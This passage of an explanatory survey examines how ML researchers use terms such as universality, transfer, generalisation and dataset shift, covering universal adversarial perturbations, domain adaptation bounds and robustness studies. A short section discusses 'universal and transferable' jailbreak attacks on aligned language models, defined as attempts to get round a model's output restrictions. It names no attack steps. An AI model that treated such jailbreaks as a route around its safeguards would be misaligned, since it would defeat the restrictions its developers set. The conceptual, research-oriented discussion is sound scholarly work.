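A high fooling rate on new images for the original network did not predict a high rate on other networks, so it was a poor basis for choosing a perturbation to attack an unknown network. The perturbations fitted on CaffeNet and VGG-F changed more than 93% of labels on their own networks, but only about 50% on average on the others. Those fitted on VGG-16 and VGG-19 had the lowest rates on their own networks and the highest averages on the others, at 62% and 61%.

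Transfer between two networks also depends on the direction. The VGG-19 perturbation changed 64.0% of VGG-F's labels, but the VGG-F perturbation changed only 42.1% of VGG-19's. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry between small networks trained on handwritten digits.

The 10% rate for random perturbations comes from CaffeNet under the ℓ2 limit, so it is only a rough baseline for the other networks. It still suggests that chance cannot account for the lowest rate in the table, 39.2%.

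The team reported one perturbation for each network, although the algorithm can produce many. Changing the order of the fitting images gave five different perturbations for GoogLeNet, no two of which had a cosine similarity above 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The table doesn't show how much the rates on other networks would vary between such perturbations. The team nevertheless concluded that adding the VGG-19 perturbation to a new image would probably mislead an unknown network. The evidence comes from five other networks, all of which assign the same ImageNet labels.

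In another experiment in the paper, the team trained VGG-F further on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed images, then computed a new universal perturbation for the resulting network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and was 80.0% when they repeated the whole procedure, so the extra training did not remove the weakness. Because each perturbation was computed for the network it was tested on, the experiment did not test transfer, which would mean trying the original perturbation on the retrained network.

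### "Doubly universal"

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define "universal" in terms of new images, and the word still has that meaning when used on its own. When they also meant other networks, they added a qualifier, as in "doubly universal" and "cross-model universality". Describing a perturbation only as universal therefore implies nothing about its effect on a second network.

The team wrote that their notion of a universal perturbation differed from the "generalization of adversarial perturbations" studied by Szegedy and colleagues, who had tested perturbations across models. The team was looking for perturbations common to most images in a distribution. Szegedy and colleagues had made a separate perturbation for every image, so their experiments could not show whether such common perturbations exist.

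Later in the paper, after testing their perturbations on several architectures, the team drew the contrast differently. They said these results also differed from those of Szegedy and colleagues, because the new perturbations were universal and the images came from ImageNet rather than MNIST. In this comparison, both teams were changing the model. The 2016 paper uses "generalize" for both new images and new networks.

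### How later authors named the two tests

In the glossary of their 2018 survey, Akhtar and Mian define universality as being "image-agnostic", meaning that the perturbation does not depend on the image, and distinguish it from good transferability, which concerns other models.

Their 2021 survey with two other colleagues is less consistent. Its glossary defines transferability as the ability of an adversarial example or perturbation to "generalise beyond the model for which it was originally computed". A few pages later, Akhtar and colleagues explain that universal perturbations got their name from their "transferability across different images (as opposed to models)". Readers need the words in brackets only because the glossary has already reserved "transferability" for models.

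In a 2020 survey with the same main title as the 2016 paper, *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues write that these perturbations "generalize well across different architectures" and transfer very well to "models other than the target model". Their "target model" is the one for which the attacker computed the perturbation, which most researchers who study transfer would call the surrogate. Their "target distribution" is the distribution of that model's training images, which specialists in domain adaptation would call the source.

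*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) has the most systematic vocabulary for transfer. The paper studies CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text, and distinguishes four properties of a perturbation. A perturbation has cross-data transferability if it works on different inputs, cross-domain transferability if it also works on images from other datasets or domains, cross-model transferability if it works on models not used to make it, and cross-task transferability if it still works when a model does a different task. A perturbation with all four properties has "super transferability".

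Each of these terms specifies what changes, so a reader can tell the tests apart even though they share a noun. But the prefixes are not standard. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues use "cross-domain" for a difference between two models in task and subject matter, while Huang and colleagues use it for a difference between the images to which the attacker adds the perturbation.

Huang and colleagues also write that universal perturbations have cross-data transferability "by design", and that perturbations made for a single image cannot have it. This accurately describes what attackers optimise for, but how well either kind works on new images is an experimental question. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had tested single-image perturbations on the whole validation set and found that they did much worse than universal perturbations of comparable size. Huang and colleagues say that their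 overview records only what a method can technically do, and they measure the extent of transferability separately.

Vassilev and colleagues use another term in their 2025 taxonomy, describing the universal perturbations of 2016 as a form of "functional attack". Their glossary defines this as an attack "optimized for a set of data in a domain rather than per data point", and has no entry for "universal".

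This definition covers how the attacker made the perturbation but not how well it works. A perturbation optimised for 500 images that failed on every other image would still be a functional attack, but it would not be universal, because the 2016 definition requires success on images drawn from the whole distribution. Vassilev and colleagues also use "functional" for certain backdoor triggers, patterns that make a model misbehave after an attacker has tampered with its training. Some of these triggers change with the input, whereas a universal perturbation is the same for every input.

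| Source | Term for success on new images | Term for success on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Universality, generalisation | Cross-model universality, generalisation |
| Akhtar and Mian | Universality | Transferability |
| Chaubey and colleagues | Image-agnostic | Generalisation, transferability |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Universality, transferability across images | Transferability |
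| Huang and colleagues | Cross-data transferability | Cross-model transferability |

### Universality in interpretability

In interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a trained network compute, universality concerns different models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Here, a feature is a property of the input that a neuron or combination of neurons responds to, such as a curve or a dog's ear. A circuit is a group of features and the weighted connections between them. Earlier researchers had suggested universality too, and Olah and colleagues mention "convergent learning" as another name for it.

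Their examples are detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas, such as the edge of an object against a blurred background. They found both in several architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and residual networks, and in networks trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet. The detectors therefore don't seem to require a particular architecture or set of training images.

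Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. One difficulty is that two features can respond to many of the same images without being the same feature. A detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body would both respond to most pictures of dogs. Better evidence would come from studying several features closely in many models and checking whether the same pattern of weights connects them in each. If the claim holds in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features". If it mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a few important models.

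In a transfer experiment, the attacker makes something using one model and applies it to another. Interpretability researchers instead compare features that each model formed during its own training, so nothing passes between the models.

Something can also be universal in one sense but not the other. A curve detector may form in every vision network, and so be universal in the sense used by Olah and colleagues, yet it responds only to images that contain curves. The 2016 perturbation computed for GoogLeNet changes that network's labels for most images, but it changes only 39.2% of the labels given by VGG-16. The older term closest to the interpretability sense is "cross-model universality", but it refers to the effect of a perturbation, not to a feature that networks share.

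The interpretability sense has lasted. Researchers who study language models still list universality, alongside features and circuits, among the basic concepts of their field.

### "Universal and transferable" attacks on language models

Both adjectives appear in the title of a 2023 paper by Zou, Wang and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Vassilev and colleagues cite. "Aligned" refers to training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Language models receive text, so the new inputs are requests instead of images. If the adjectives keep their meanings from image research, a universal attack works with many requests and a transferable attack works on many models.

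The word "universal" is less clear when it stands alone, as in "universal jailbreak". Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by a system's own user meant to get round restrictions on the model's output. This definition does not depend on how many requests or models the attack works for, so a "universal" jailbreak could be one that works for most forbidden requests to one model, or one that works on most models for a single request.

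The 2016 definition shows what a precise claim would have to include. Its f, P and 1 − δ correspond to the model, the range of requests and the share of attempts that succeed. The size limit ξ is harder to apply to text, because words cannot change by small amounts as pixels can, and a slight edit can alter what a request means.

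## Generalisation and dataset shift: the names for a change of data

New inputs to a trained model can come from the same distribution as its training data or from a different one. Researchers use the term "generalisation" in both cases. They also have many names for the ways a distribution can change, and some of these names have several meanings.

### The generalisation gap

Most models do better on their training examples than on other examples from the same distribution, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. If R̂(f) is the average loss of model f on its training examples, the gap is R(f, P) − R̂(f). Nobody can compute R(f, P) exactly, because it is an average over every possible draw from P, so developers estimate it on test data. One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on half of MNIST had a gap of 2.4 points.

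If the model has to work on a different distribution Q, its average loss there has three parts:

R(f, Q) = R̂(f) + [R(f, P) − R̂(f)] + [R(f, Q) − R(f, P)].

The first bracket is the generalisation gap and the second is the effect of the new distribution. In the invented example of the two cameras, model A had error rates of 8% on ordinary test images and 29% on the other camera's images. If its error rate on the training images was 2%, the 29% consists of 2 points of training error, a generalisation gap of 6 points, and 21 points from the new images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that classical generalisation theory deals only with the difference between the training examples and P. More training images from the old camera would probably reduce the 6-point gap, but might not reduce the 21 points from the new images.

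Some authors use "generalisation gap" to mean a difference between two models. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) use it for the difference in test error between an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one. They prove that more training data widens this gap in some simple settings, which does not mean that either model's training and test errors move further apart.

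### Held-out, shifted and out-of-distribution data

"Held-out" means that the developers kept some examples out of training, while "shifted" means that the test data has a different distribution from the training data. A random split of one collection produces held-out data with no shift, but other splits produce data that is both held-out and shifted. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) mentions a machine translation experiment in which the researchers put the longer sentences in the test data. Those sentences came from the same collection as the training data but had a different distribution.

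"Out-of-distribution" can describe a whole test set or a single input. Hupkes and colleagues apply it to any evaluation in which the test distribution differs from the training distribution, so for them it means the same as "shifted". In out-of-distribution detection, a detector scores a single input x and flags it if the score is too low to be plausible under P. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats this as a statistical test on one sample.

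A test set can be shifted even if it contains no input that a detector should flag. Suppose 50% of the patients in a hospital's training data are ill, but 70% of the patients in its test data are. The distribution has changed, although every patient in the test data could have appeared in the training data. *Contextures* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for cases like this, in which every input that can occur under the test distribution Q can also occur under the training distribution P.

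The term "out-of-distribution" also doesn't specify what changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn by trial and error. For these systems, the term can mean a change in their starting situations, their observations, the behaviour of their surroundings or their rewards.

### The definitions of 2012

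Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tried to standardise the vocabulary. They recommended "dataset shift", a term from an earlier book, whenever the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs and labels differs between training and test. They also divided classification problems by causal direction into X→Y problems, where the input determines the label (a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud), and Y→X problems, where the label determines the input (a disease causes symptoms).

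| Name | Kind of problem | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X→Y | P(x) | P(y given x) |
| Prior probability shift | Y→X | P(y) | P(x given y) |
| Concept shift | X→Y | P(y given x) | P(x) |
| Concept shift | Y→X | P(x given y) | P(y) |

P(y given x) is the probability of each label for a particular input. In the remaining cases, both factors change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues gave these cases no separate name because they considered them rarer and too hard to solve at the time.

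Their example of covariate shift has one number x as its input and a label of 0 or 1. The training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, each cluster following a normal distribution with variance 0.5. The labels follow the rule

P(y = 1 given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x / 0.2)).

This probability is 0.5 at x = 0, about 0.92 at x = 0.5 and more than 0.99 at x = 1, so labels are uncertain only near zero. In the test data the clusters move to −1 and 1, but the labelling rule stays the same.

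The best possible model outputs 1 when x is positive and 0 when it is negative, both before and after the shift. About 1.7% of the training inputs lie within 0.5 of zero, compared with 22% of the test inputs. The best model's error rate therefore rises from about 0.5% to about 6%. No other model could do better on the test data, so a drop in accuracy after a shift does not prove that the model has a defect.

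Because P(y given x) stays the same, developers can estimate the new error rate without labels from the new distribution. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by P_test(x)/P_train(x). In the example above, an input at 0 would get a weight of about 20 and an input at 2 a weight of about 0.37. The method fails for inputs that never occur in the training data, since there is nothing to weight.

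Moreno-Torres and colleagues give another example to show that covariate shift can do harm, but it does not fit their own definition of covariate shift. Classes 0 and 1 cluster around −1.5 and 1.5 in training, so the best boundary between them is 0. In the test data, class 1 moves to 0.5 and the best boundary moves to −0.5. An input of −0.25 then most probably belongs to class 0 in training and to class 1 in the test, so P(y given x) has changed too. Under a true covariate shift, the best label for each input stays the same. A model can still do worse, either because more inputs are ambiguous or because it learned little about inputs that were rare in training.

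A prior probability shift does move the best boundary. In their example, the classes stay centred at −1.5 and 1.5, but class 1 grows from 50% of the data to 80%, which moves the best boundary from 0 to about −0.23. A model that keeps the old boundary misclassifies about 1.7% of the test data, compared with 1.3% for the best boundary.

### Concept shift is a change in the world

In the example of concept shift, the inputs keep their old distribution but the labels follow a new rule. An input of 2 almost certainly had label 1 in training and almost certainly has label 0 in the test. The model's parameters have not changed, so it still predicts 1. The relation between inputs and labels in the world has changed, which a phrase such as "model drift" tends to obscure.

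Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "It doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. A model that learned from software reviews will classify the sentence as negative in both. They point out that when one input has contradictory labels in training and test, it is unclear which answer would count as good generalisation. Developers can remove the contradiction by adding the type of product to the input. The two reviews are then different inputs with different labels, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift, so the kind of shift depends partly on what the developers chose to record.

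### Rival names

Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that other authors had referred to dataset shift in general as "concept shift", "concept drift", "changes of classification", "changing environments", "contrast mining in classification learning", "fracture points" or "fractures between data". They called this inconsistent naming a "disservice to the field" because it makes literature searches difficult and confuses the discussion.

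Authors also defined the same name in conflicting ways. Several defined covariate shift as a change in P(x) that leaves P(y given x) unchanged, but one paper defined it as a change in P(y given x). Someone searching for "covariate shift" would have found work on opposite conditions and missed work on the right condition that used the name "population drift".

Their own paper also uses the terms inconsistently. Its formal definition of prior probability shift keeps P(x given y) fixed, but its closing summary keeps P(y given x) fixed. Its formal definition of "dataset shift" includes all the narrower types, but the summary reserves the term for cases that none of the narrower names fit.

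Hupkes and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for language research, where they found little agreement about what good generalisation is. By their rough definition, a model generalises well if it can "transfer" what it has learned to new situations, so in their field "transfer" is part of the definition of "generalisation". Their preprint classifies 619 experiments from 449 papers, and the published version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), classifies more than 700. They sort shifts only by changes in P(x) and P(y given x), regardless of cause.

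| What changes | Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Hupkes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| P(x) only | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
| P(y given x) only | Concept shift | Label shift |
| Both | Dataset shift, with no narrower name | Full shift |
| P(y), while P(x given y) stays the same | Prior probability shift | Full shift, by their formulas |

"Label shift" is an unfortunate name, because many statisticians use it for a change in P(y). The last row follows from probability theory. For example, if ill patients become more common while the symptoms of ill and healthy patients stay the same, symptoms become more common overall, and a patient with a given symptom is more likely to be ill.

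The taxonomy adds two categories to fit how people run experiments. "Multiple shifts" covers studies with more than one change, such as one between pre-training and fine-tuning and another between fine-tuning and testing. "Assumed shift" covers studies in which researchers claim a shift without checking it, sometimes because the model's developers never released its training data. This category is useful for large language models, because a test that looks new to the experimenter may have been in the training data.

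The taxonomy also classifies studies by where the shift occurs. Some studies test a finished model on new data. Others train a pre-trained model further on a new dataset, then test it on data from that same dataset to measure how well it learned. The second design changes the model as well as the data, but the taxonomy classifies both as generalisation.

"Semantic shift" had at least three meanings in 2025 and 2026. In *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, it means that the test data contain none of the training labels. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), it means a change in the relation between input and label, which is close to concept shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses it for a change in some hidden factor, such as an instruction, that the input may not clearly show. The term could therefore cover a new animal species, a new grading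 rule or an unrecorded change of instructions, and a developer would respond to each differently.

### Whether an adversarial example is a change of data

Moreno-Torres and colleagues list adversarial classification among the causes of dataset shift. Spammers, for example, rewrite their messages to get past a filter, so the messages the filter receives after deployment differ from those it learned from. An adversary can produce any kind of shift. Adversarial images also fit this description, because the model stays fixed while the altered images have a different distribution from the training images.

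The main reason to keep a separate name is that the attacker chooses the inputs in response to a particular model. An ordinary shift changes the distribution from P to a Q that doesn't depend on which model the developers trained. Write Q_f for the distribution of images altered to mislead f. If the developers replace f with g, an attacker with access to g produces Q_g instead, so R(f, Q_f) and R(g, Q_g) differ in both the model and the data. A transfer test uses the same data for both models, comparing R(f, Q_f) with R(g, Q_f).

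Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe this feedback, in which adversaries keep adapting the test data to the classifier's output. They also distinguish the causes of a shift from its kinds. Under this distinction, "adversarial" describes how the new inputs arose, while "covariate shift" and "concept shift" describe what changed as a result, so the same images can fit both descriptions. But if a paper reports only a shift and not which model the attacker used, readers can't tell whether a low error rate means that the tested model is robust or that the attacker was targeting a different one.

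Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, instead call a shift natural if the images are unmodified and synthetic if someone has modified them to test robustness. Adversarial examples therefore count as synthetic shift, along with noise and artificial fog. Images of either kind may or may not be chosen for the model under test, and the paper's tests include all four combinations.

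| | Same images for every model | Images chosen for the model under test |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | ImageNetV2, a new version of the ImageNet test set | The frame a model handles worst in a short stretch of video |
| Modified | Images with added noise or fog | Adversarial examples |

ImageNet-A has features of both transfer across models and generalisation across data. Its makers downloaded labelled photographs and kept those that one ResNet-50 network misclassified. Every later model is tested on the same photographs, but their selection depended on ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The test resembles a transfer experiment in which ResNet-50 is the surrogate and selection replaces perturbation.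 *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, accordingly lists the set as "natural adversarial".

Conversely, researchers sometimes use the term "distribution shift" when testing adversarial robustness. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark called "Real-world distribution shifts". Contestants have to prove that a digit classifier correctly labels every image that a generative model can produce from one original within a certain range of slanting distortions. Such a proof is a guarantee against the worst case in that range, which is how researchers usually define adversarial robustness.

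### Adversarially robust generalisation

The generalisation gap has a counterpart for models under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the robust error of f as

Pr[some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P.

As before, ε limits the change to each pixel. Robust generalisation concerns how far the error on attacked test images exceeds the error on attacked training images. Both sets come from one distribution before the attacker alters them, so the comparison is between training data and held-out data, as in the ordinary generalisation gap.

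Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack. Its accuracy on test images under attack was 47%, about 50 points lower. Without an attack, it labelled about 87% of the test images correctly, so it was mostly robustness that failed to generalise. They write that robustness "does not transfer to the test set", using "transfer" for a change of data. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was about 90%, with only a small gap between training and test images.

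They explain the difference partly by the amount of data that robustness requires. In their main theoretical model, an input has d features, and the average inputs of the two classes are negatives of each other. Each feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4). They prove that one training example is enough to learn a simple classifier with at most 1% ordinary error, but that low robust error requires a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d.

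For example, a dataset might have a million features with class averages of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 10. The classifier multiplies each feature of a new input by the corresponding feature of its one training example and adds up the products. The averages contribute about 1,000,000 to this score and noise typically changes it by about 100,000, so the sign is almost always right. The training example's features have an average size of about 8, so an attacker who changes every feature of the input by only 0.25 in the harmful direction can shift the score by 0.25 × 8 × 1,000,000, or 2,000,000, which reverses the sign. If the classifier uses the average of ten training examples, much of the noise cancels and the attacker can remove only about 660,000 of the 1,000,000.

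Schmidt and colleagues also prove that any learning algorithm in this model needs at least on the order of ε²√d / log d examples, so none can do much better. This result may not hold for real photographs, which may contain less noise or have a structure that an algorithm can exploit. In their second theoretical model, where every feature is either −1 or 1, rounding each feature to the nearer value removes the perturbation, and one example is again enough. They suggest that MNIST is easy for this reason, since most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

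Later work qualified the title's claim. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into two parts, one for accuracy and one for the stability of predictions under perturbation. Checking stability needs no labels, so much of the extra data can be unlabelled. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more training data can help or hurt the accuracy of adversarially trained models on unperturbed images.

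The lower bound in the 2018 paper relies on a single perturbation for each class that defeats every learning algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues call this perturbation "transferable across examples as well as across architectures and learning procedures", using one adjective for both new inputs and new models. They add that the same bound holds if the adversary moves the class average instead of individual inputs. In this special case, an adversarial perturbation and a dataset shift are the same mathematical change. Because the label comes first and the input depends on it, this change would be a concept shift under the 2012 definitions.

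### Robustness to natural distribution shift

Taori and colleagues wanted to know whether the methods that protect models against modified images also help with unmodified images from a new source. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Higher accuracy on ordinary test images nearly always came with higher accuracy on shifted ones, so they needed a measure that separates robustness from general accuracy. Their measure, effective robustness, is

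ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with the same acc₁. They fitted β to 78 models trained without any special method for robustness. If such models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually reach 70% on the shifted set, a model with 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

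A method with a positive ρ may still not be worth using, because it may lower both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ from applying the method to a given model.

On ImageNetV2 the standard models followed the fitted trend almost exactly, and few other models performed above it. Robustness to modified images poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24 for corruptions such as noise and blur and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Training on larger and more varied data helped most consistently, but even in the best case it only reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Quantity alone was not enough, since one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

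The abstract summarises this as "little to no transfer of robustness" from synthetic to natural shift. The model stays the same, and the question is whether its good performance on one kind of data predicts good performance on another. A reader who knows "transfer" from adversarial transferability could easily think it means moving robustness to a different model.

Adversarial training improved effective robustness on natural tests that also measured worst-case performance. On two collections of video frames, where the score depends on the frame each model handles worst, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. Among adversarially trained ResNet-50 models, however, average relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points, because the training had reduced their ordinary accuracy so much. Adversarial training helped most clearly on ImageNet-R,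 a set of sculptures, paintings and other renditions, where one adversarially trained model was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

More recent studies distinguish "adversarial robustness" from "out-of-distribution robustness". *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses both terms, but tests the latter only on familiar objects in new contexts or styles, such as sketches. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses "continuous nuisance shifts" for changes that gradually grow stronger, such as snow. In its tests of more than 40 classifiers, visual state-space models, a newer type of architecture, were more robust than vision transformers and convolutional networks. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* lists OODRobustBench, a benchmark that combines the two kinds of robustness by measuring adversarial robustness under 23 natural shifts.

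### Which regularities carry over to new cases

Under covariate shift, P(y given x) stays the same by definition, but training data cannot show whether this holds for inputs they do not contain. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that generalisation to a new distribution is possible only if the old and new conditions are related. The philosopher Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, treats this as part of the problem of induction. Philosophers use "projection" for extending an observed regularity to new times, places or cases, and ask which regularities are "projectable".

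In the 1950s Nelson Goodman showed that observations alone cannot determine which generalisation to apply to new cases. He defined "grue" to apply to things observed before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald observed before t is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they predict different colours for emeralds first observed after t. Similarly, two models can give the same outputs on all inputs from a distribution P but different outputs on inputs from another distribution Q, in which case no amount of test data from P will show which model to use on Q.

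Goodman answered that "green" is established in our language because using it has worked in the past. Corfield thinks we also rely on knowing enough about minerals and light to doubt that an emerald's colour depends on when someone first looks at it. He applies the same reasoning to handwritten digits where the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images. The distribution has shifted, but someone who knows that this pixel is irrelevant to which digit is shown can remove the shift by dropping the pixel from the input. If the variables had meaningless names, the same numbers would give much less reason for confidence.

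If time and place count as inputs, all learning involves covariate shift, because every prediction concerns a moment outside the training data. People use their knowledge of causes and natural kinds to decide which of these differences to ignore. Someone who sees an unfamiliar animal suckling its young can infer a lot about its anatomy. If the first 20 animals of the species all had a bald patch, Corfield expects the observer to suspect a local skin disease before concluding that the whole species has bald patches.

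## Transfer in domain adaptation and transfer learning

Developers often have plenty of labelled data for one job and very little for the job they care about. In transfer learning, they use knowledge gained from the first job's data to do better on the second. This use of "transfer" is older than the one in attack research. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) traces the concept to a 1991 paper by Pratt and colleagues, which appeared more than twenty years before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples.

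### Domains and tasks

Pan and Yang (2010), in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, define a domain as a set of possible inputs together with a distribution P(x) over them. A task is a set of possible labels together with the rule P(y given x) that links inputs to labels. Transfer learning aims to improve a model for a target task in a target domain by using knowledge from a source task in a source domain. If both the domains and the tasks are the same, the problem is ordinary machine learning.

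Pan and Yang illustrate this with document classification, where the features of a document are the words it contains. The domains of two collections differ if the collections are in different languages, because the sets of possible inputs differ, or if they are in the same language but on different topics, because the distributions P(x) differ. The tasks differ if one collection has two categories and the other has ten.

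Their other examples include a system that works out a phone's position from the strength of nearby WiFi signals. The readings vary with the time and the device, and collecting readings at known positions is expensive. Developers therefore want to adapt a system trained on one device's readings (the source domain) to another device (the target domain). Because the devices supply the data, switching devices changes the data and not the model.

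*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) includes the labelling rule in its definition of a domain. Suppose two people receive the same kinds of email but disagree about what is spam. Under this definition their inboxes are two domains, while Pan and Yang would call them one domain with two tasks. A paper about a "change of domain" may therefore allow or rule out a change in the correct labels.

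### What developers know about the target domain

Transfer learning is the broadest term. In its most common form, developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on some labelled examples of the target task. Pan and Yang call this "inductive" transfer learning if the source and target tasks differ.

In domain adaptation, the task usually stays the same while the domain changes. Developers have inputs from the target domain but few or no labels. For example, a company might have a spam filter for its current users and a new user's unlabelled inbox. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* describes domain adaptation as the case where P(x) differs, which resembles covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues do not require the labelling rule to stay the same, but the method works only if some model does well in both domains.

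In domain generalisation, developers normally have no data from the target domain during training. They train on one or more source domains, such as scans from several hospitals, and hope the model will work at a hospital that contributed no scans.

| | Target inputs available in training | Target labels available in training | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning by fine-tuning | Yes | Some | Often new |
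| Domain adaptation | Yes | Few or none | Usually the same |
| Domain generalisation | No | No | Usually the same |

Some authors do not keep these terms distinct. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats "domain generalization" and "domain transferability" as synonyms, and its definition allows developers to fine-tune the model for the target domain. That is transfer learning by the usual definitions, so a good result would not show that the model works in a domain it was not trained on.

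### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David and colleagues wanted to know when a model trained in one domain will work in another. They consider models that answer 0 or 1, and write H for the set of models a developer could choose from. Let P now be the source domain and Q the target domain, each including its labelling rule, and let R be the error rate. For every model f in H,

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

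The left-hand side is the target error and R(f, P) is the source error. The distance d(P, Q) depends only on the inputs. Two models in H may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and ½ d(P, Q) is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models. The term λ is the smallest value of R(h, P) + R(h, Q) for a single model h in H. It is large when no model in H can do well in both domains.

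A hypothetical spam filter illustrates the terms. It gives each email a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold, so H contains one model for each threshold. The current users' emails have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and these users consider everything above 5 spam. A new user's emails have scores spread evenly from 2 to 12, and this user considers everything above 6 spam.

The company's filter uses a threshold of 5, so its source error is 0. Two filters classify an email differently when its score lies between their thresholds. Thresholds of 0 and 2 give different results for 20% of the current users' emails and none of the new user's, and no other pair gives a larger gap, so ½ d(P, Q) is 0.2. A threshold of 5.5 misclassifies 5% of the emails in each domain, and no threshold gives a lower total error, so λ is 0.1. The bound on the target error is therefore 0 + 0.2 + 0.1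 = 0.3. The actual target error is 0.1, because the filter misclassifies only the new user's emails with scores between 5 and 6.

The definition of λ also gives a lower limit on the target error. No model's source and target errors can add up to less than λ, so the target error must be at least λ minus the source error. Here that limit is 0.1, which equals the true target error.

The proof compares f with h*, the model that achieves λ. When f is wrong about a target email, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The target error of f is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the models' rate of disagreement in the target domain. That rate exceeds their rate in the source domain by at most ½ d(P, Q). The models can disagree about a source email only when one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities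 gives the bound.

The filter keeps its threshold of 5 while the emails change, so the bound concerns a change of data. It limits R(f, Q) − R(f, P), the extra error due to the new distribution. Other models are used only to measure the distance between the distributions and the achievable error. Accordingly, *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) examines when a classifier can "generalize" from a source to a target domain.

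### What unlabelled data can and cannot show

Developers can estimate d(P, Q) without target labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse it does, the closer the domains are. Because the estimate comes from a finite sample, Ben-David and colleagues add the following term to the bound:

4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m].

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, v is the VC dimension of H (a measure of how flexible its models are), and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. The threshold filters have v = 1, so if δ is 0.05, the term is about 0.19 with 10,000 emails from each domain and about 0.02 with a million. A large neural network has a far higher VC dimension, so the bound is more useful for showing what affects the network's error than for predicting it.

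Unlabelled data cannot determine λ, however much of it there is. Suppose another new user receives the same emails as the one above but enjoys advertising and objects to everything with a score below 6. The distance is still 0.2 because the inputs have not changed, but λ rises to 0.9 and the filter misclassifies 90% of this user's emails.

Once the new user labels a few emails, the company can train on both domains by minimising α times the target error plus 1 − α times the source error. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d(P, Q) + λ). For the first new user, with α = 0.5, this bound is 0.15. In their tests on classifying review sentiment, intermediate values of α did better than using only source data, using only target data or weighting every example equally.

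If the company moves the threshold from 5 to 6 and measures the improvement on the new user's email, it is comparing two models on the same data.

### Adversarial domain adaptation involves no attack

The bound suggests adapting a model by finding features that have nearly the same distribution in both domains, so that the distance becomes small. Developers often do this by training two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to predict which domain an input came from, based on its features. A feature extractor learns to make the discriminator fail while keeping the features useful for predicting the source labels. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the method as maximising the discriminator's errors. In domain generalisation, where there are no target inputs, the discriminator has to distinguish between source domains.

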